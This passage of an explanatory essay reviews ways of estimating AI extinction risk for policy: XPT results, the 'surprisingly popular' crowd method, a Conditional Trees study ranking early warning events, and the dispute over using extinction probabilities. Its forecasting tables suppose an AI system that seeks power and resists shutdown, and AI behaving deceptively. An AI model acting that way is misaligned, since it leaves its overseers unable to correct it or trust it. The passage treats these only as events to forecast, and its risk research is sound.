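The XPT's organisers found that participants who were better at predicting other people's answers tended to give lower estimates of the long-run risks. This is a reason to move towards the lower estimates if predicting others well is a sign of good judgment. It may be, since someone who misjudges colleagues after talking to them for months may also misjudge AI.

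However, the pattern could appear even if everyone had equally good judgment. People often assume that others think as they do. Suppose a group's median estimate is 1%, and two members each guess that the median equals their own estimate. If one believes 0.1% and the other 20%, they miss by 0.9 and 19 percentage points, and the second person's squared error is more than 400 times as large. As ratios, the errors are much closer, at factors of 10 and 20. A score based on percentage points therefore favours people with low estimates whenever the group's median is low.

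The mix of participants could matter too. Superforecasters outnumbered experts, especially among those who stayed to the end, and most superforecasters thought the risks were small. They may have found it easy to predict the answers of people like themselves. In a tournament full of worried AI researchers, people with high estimates might well have predicted others best.

Accuracy on the XPT's resolved questions was almost unrelated to estimates of long-run risk, so the scores available so far give little support to the idea that better judgment explains the result. A better test would take people who gave the same estimate of the risk and check whether those who predicted other people's answers well also did better on AI questions that later resolved. Without such a test, the official has little reason to lower the estimate.

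### Finding an informed minority

A crowd's most common answer can be wrong even when some of its members know the right one. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, proposed asking each person what they think the answer is and how they think other people will answer. The organiser then chooses the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one given by more people than the crowd predicted.

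Suppose 100 people have to say whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Sixty say yes, and expect 90% of people to agree because Philadelphia is so well known. Forty know that the capital is Harrisburg, but also know how common the mistake is, so they expect 75% to say yes. On average, the 100 people predict that 84% will say yes and 16% will say no, but 40% say no. "No" is much more popular than predicted, so the organiser correctly chooses it even though most people said yes.

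The method works here because the people who know the answer also know something about other people's ignorance. It doesn't need track records, so an organiser can use it on a single unusual question. MIT News reports that the method made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting across tests that included state capitals, general knowledge, skin diagnoses by dermatologists and the prices of artworks. It also made 24.2% fewer than a vote weighted by people's confidence.

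Somebody could have known the answers to those questions at the time. Seung told PsyPost that the method assumes that specialised information exists, but not who has it. For AI extinction, that information may not exist, because nobody has seen the outcome, though some people may have better arguments than others.

If the method is used anyway, the result can depend on how people expect others to answer. Suppose 30 of 100 people say that the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 is above 1%, and expect 60% of people to agree with them. The other 70 say it isn't, and expect 20% to disagree with them. The average prediction is that 32% will say the risk is above 1%. Only 30% do, so the organiser chooses the lower range. If the 70 had expected 15% instead of 20%, the average prediction would have been 28.5%, and the organiser would have chosen the higher range, even though nobody's view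 of the risk had changed.

The method also chooses between answers instead of producing a probability. If asked whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, someone who puts the chance at 3% and someone who puts it at 0.38% will both answer "no". The official would have to ask about ranges, as in the example, to learn anything about their disagreement.

Non-experts could contribute more on questions that someone can already answer, such as whether current AI systems can do a particular laboratory task. A large survey might include a few people who have tried it, and the official wouldn't need to identify them beforehand. Their answers would improve the facts behind a risk estimate, though the successful tests were not about AI.

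### Looking for nearer events that would change the estimate

An official can find out which events in the next few years should change a probability for 2100, instead of trying to improve the probability itself. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), a paper for the Forecasting Research Institute, tested a way of doing this. A conditional tree is a diagram in which each branch represents an event happening or not happening and ends with a new estimate of the final outcome.

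Researchers interviewed 21 experts, most of whom worked on AI risk, and three superforecasters, for about an hour each. Interviewees estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then suggested earlier events that were at least 10% likely and would change that estimate a lot. Interviewees could win $1,000 if one of their suggestions became one of the most useful questions. The researchers turned the suggestions into 75 forecasting questions with detailed rules.

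To compare the questions, they calculated each one's value of information, which is how much learning the answer would be expected to reduce someone's uncertainty. The uncertainty about an event with probability *p* is

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*).

It is zero when *p* is 0 or 1, and largest when *p* is one half. Suppose someone's current estimate of extinction is *u*. They give an earlier event a probability *k*, and their estimate would become *u*₁ if it happened and *u*₀ if it didn't. The value of information is

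*H*(*u*) − *kH*(*u*₁) − (1 − *k*)*H*(*u*₀).

Dividing this by *H*(*u*) gives the share of the person's uncertainty that the answer would be expected to remove.

For example, suppose someone puts the chance of extinction at 1%, thinks a warning sign has a 20% chance of appearing, and would raise their estimate to 3% if it did. To be consistent, they must lower it to 0.5% if the sign doesn't appear, because 20% of 3% plus 80% of 0.5% equals 1%. Their uncertainty, measured as entropy with natural logarithms, is 0.0560 now and would average 0.0521 after they learned whether the sign appeared, a reduction of 6.9%. An event that would raise the estimate to 10%, but has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, would reduce uncertainty by an average of 0.26%.

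Eight superforecasters answered all the questions, spending about a minute on each. The researchers used these answers, and similar ratings by people familiar with the experts' views, to choose a shorter list for more careful forecasts. The superforecasters were sceptical of AI risk, putting the chance of extinction at 0.25% on average. Eleven concerned experts, who averaged 16.8%, each rated a few of the questions. The table shows the average share of uncertainty that each answer would remove. "Aligned" means that an AI system reliably acts as people intend.

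| Event | Deadline | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people, and the response does little to prevent a repeat | 2050 | 6.3% | not asked |
| AI shuts many people out of their money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 2030 | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| Developers try to shut down a costly AI system that has sought power | 2050 | 1.6% | 3.0% |
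| AI spending is huge, alignment looks hard and politicians pay little attention | 2070 | 0.5% | 10.2% |
| No AI system is both highly capable and convincingly aligned | 2070 | 0.4% | 14.7% |

The superforecasters mostly looked for concrete harm, while the experts cared more about whether anyone had solved alignment. On average, the superforecasters would even lower their estimate if no capable, aligned system existed by 2070, perhaps because this would suggest that nobody had built AI that capable. An official who tracked only the events one group considered important could therefore miss those that would change the other group's mind.

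These rankings are fragile. With so few people, none of the differences between individual questions was statistically significant. One superforecaster accounts for most of the 3.6% for AI shutting people out of ordinary life, and the other seven averaged about 0.5%. That one superforecaster gave the event a 0.5% chance but would raise their extinction estimate from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. The superforecasters' quick ratings were almost uncorrelated with their careful ones for questions with 2030 deadlines, but much more consistent with them for later questions.

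Even so, among questions with deadlines up to 2030, the superforecasters found those from the interviews nine times as informative, on average, as some of the most popular AI questions on Metaculus and Manifold. They expected to learn almost nothing about extinction from whether a language model would beat a top chess player. Similarly, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)* reports that near-term economic effects and many AI capabilities were weak cruxes, though they are commonly discussed.

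None of the questions in the table has a deadline before 2030. A dramatic event could resolve some of them early, but a "no" has to wait until the deadline. A lower-ranked question, on whether AI would behave deceptively by 2030, is easier to resolve "yes" because it requires a leading lab to publicly report that one of its most advanced systems engaged in deceptive behaviour, and a published safety report might be enough. The superforecasters had given this a 32% chance and the experts 66%. McCaslin and colleagues suggest surveying participants again once questions resolve, to see whether they change their estimates as much as they said they would.

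Thinking through combinations of events may change people's minds. Seven of the superforecasters later estimated the risk under all 16 combinations of four events. By then, two of them had raised their overall estimates since the main survey, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. News about AI in the intervening months could also explain the increases.

Non-experts can contribute to a conditional tree even if the official ignores their probabilities. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* points out that someone who reads another person's tree may find a consideration they had missed. They can then add it and use their own numbers. A nurse or a bank clerk might know how an AI failure would spread through a hospital or a payment system, without having any idea how likely extinction is.

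The evidence for this is thin, because the study interviewed no ordinary members of the public. Experts' suggestions covered subjects that platform users had largely neglected. Existing platform questions fully or mostly covered only two of the 31 suggestions about alignment. But platform users weren't trying to write questions informative about extinction, and nobody offered them $1,000 to do so. McCaslin and colleagues think paid crowdsourcing might make the process cheaper, but they didn't test it.

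Skilled generalists have a clearer role. The experts were willing to suggest events but much less willing to rate them, so the superforecasters did most of the rating. The institute also put the extinction question and four of the best indicators on Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), where anyone can forecast them.

### The case against using extinction probabilities

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments shouldn't base policy on probabilities of AI extinction. A probability can rest on a record of similar cases, as when an insurer uses past accidents to set a premium, or on an accepted model, as when astronomers calculate whether an asteroid will hit the Earth. Without either, it can rest on the judgment of a forecaster who has been accurate on comparable questions. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasts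 of AI extinction have none of these supports.

Past harm from AI is a poor basis for estimating extinction risk. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal considers extrapolating from deaths caused by AI so far. There are too few to establish a trend, and the calculation would probably give a very low chance of extinction. But that estimate would describe today's technology, while people worried about extinction are worried about future systems.

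Pooling forecasts doesn't help if none of them has a sound basis. A median of 3% looks like a measurement, and people who quote it rarely explain how weak its basis is. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that make sense across a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible.

Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replies that stating beliefs as probabilities makes people accountable, because others can track who forecasts AI progress accurately. Hickman, who worked at Metaculus, sees probabilities as a supplement to scenario planning and other methods, not a replacement. This is a good argument for publishing forecasts of AI progress but a weaker one for publishing extinction probabilities, since people who forecast benchmarks well may not forecast extinction well.

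*P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), an episode of the podcast Doom Debates, accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of misunderstanding Bayesian reasoning, in which a probability expresses how strongly someone believes something. On that view, people can give a probability for an event with no precedent. But even if the probability honestly summarizes someone's beliefs, it may not give an official any reason to adopt them.

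A stronger reply is that officials can't avoid relying on some estimate. The safety rule in the earlier example is worth adopting only if the risk is at least 1%, so an official who rejects it is implicitly treating the risk as lower than that. Narayanan and Kapoor face the same problem when they argue that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, because that is also a judgment about an unprecedented event, with no scored record to support it.

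Their advice works best for cheap policies with other benefits, such as requiring companies to report accidents. It helps less with an expensive policy that is worthwhile only if the risk is substantial. For that decision, the official needs a view on whether the risk is above 1%, but doesn't need to know whether it is 3% or 6%. Publishing the range of estimates and the reasons for them would help more than a single median.

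If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, AI experts have no demonstrated advantage in turning arguments about extinction into probabilities. Outsiders don't have one either, so this is a reason to let them question the experts' assumptions, which they can do without a forecasting record, but not to replace the experts' number with the public's. There is little evidence so far that such questioning improves experts' estimates, and eight weeks of debate with sceptics changed them only a little.
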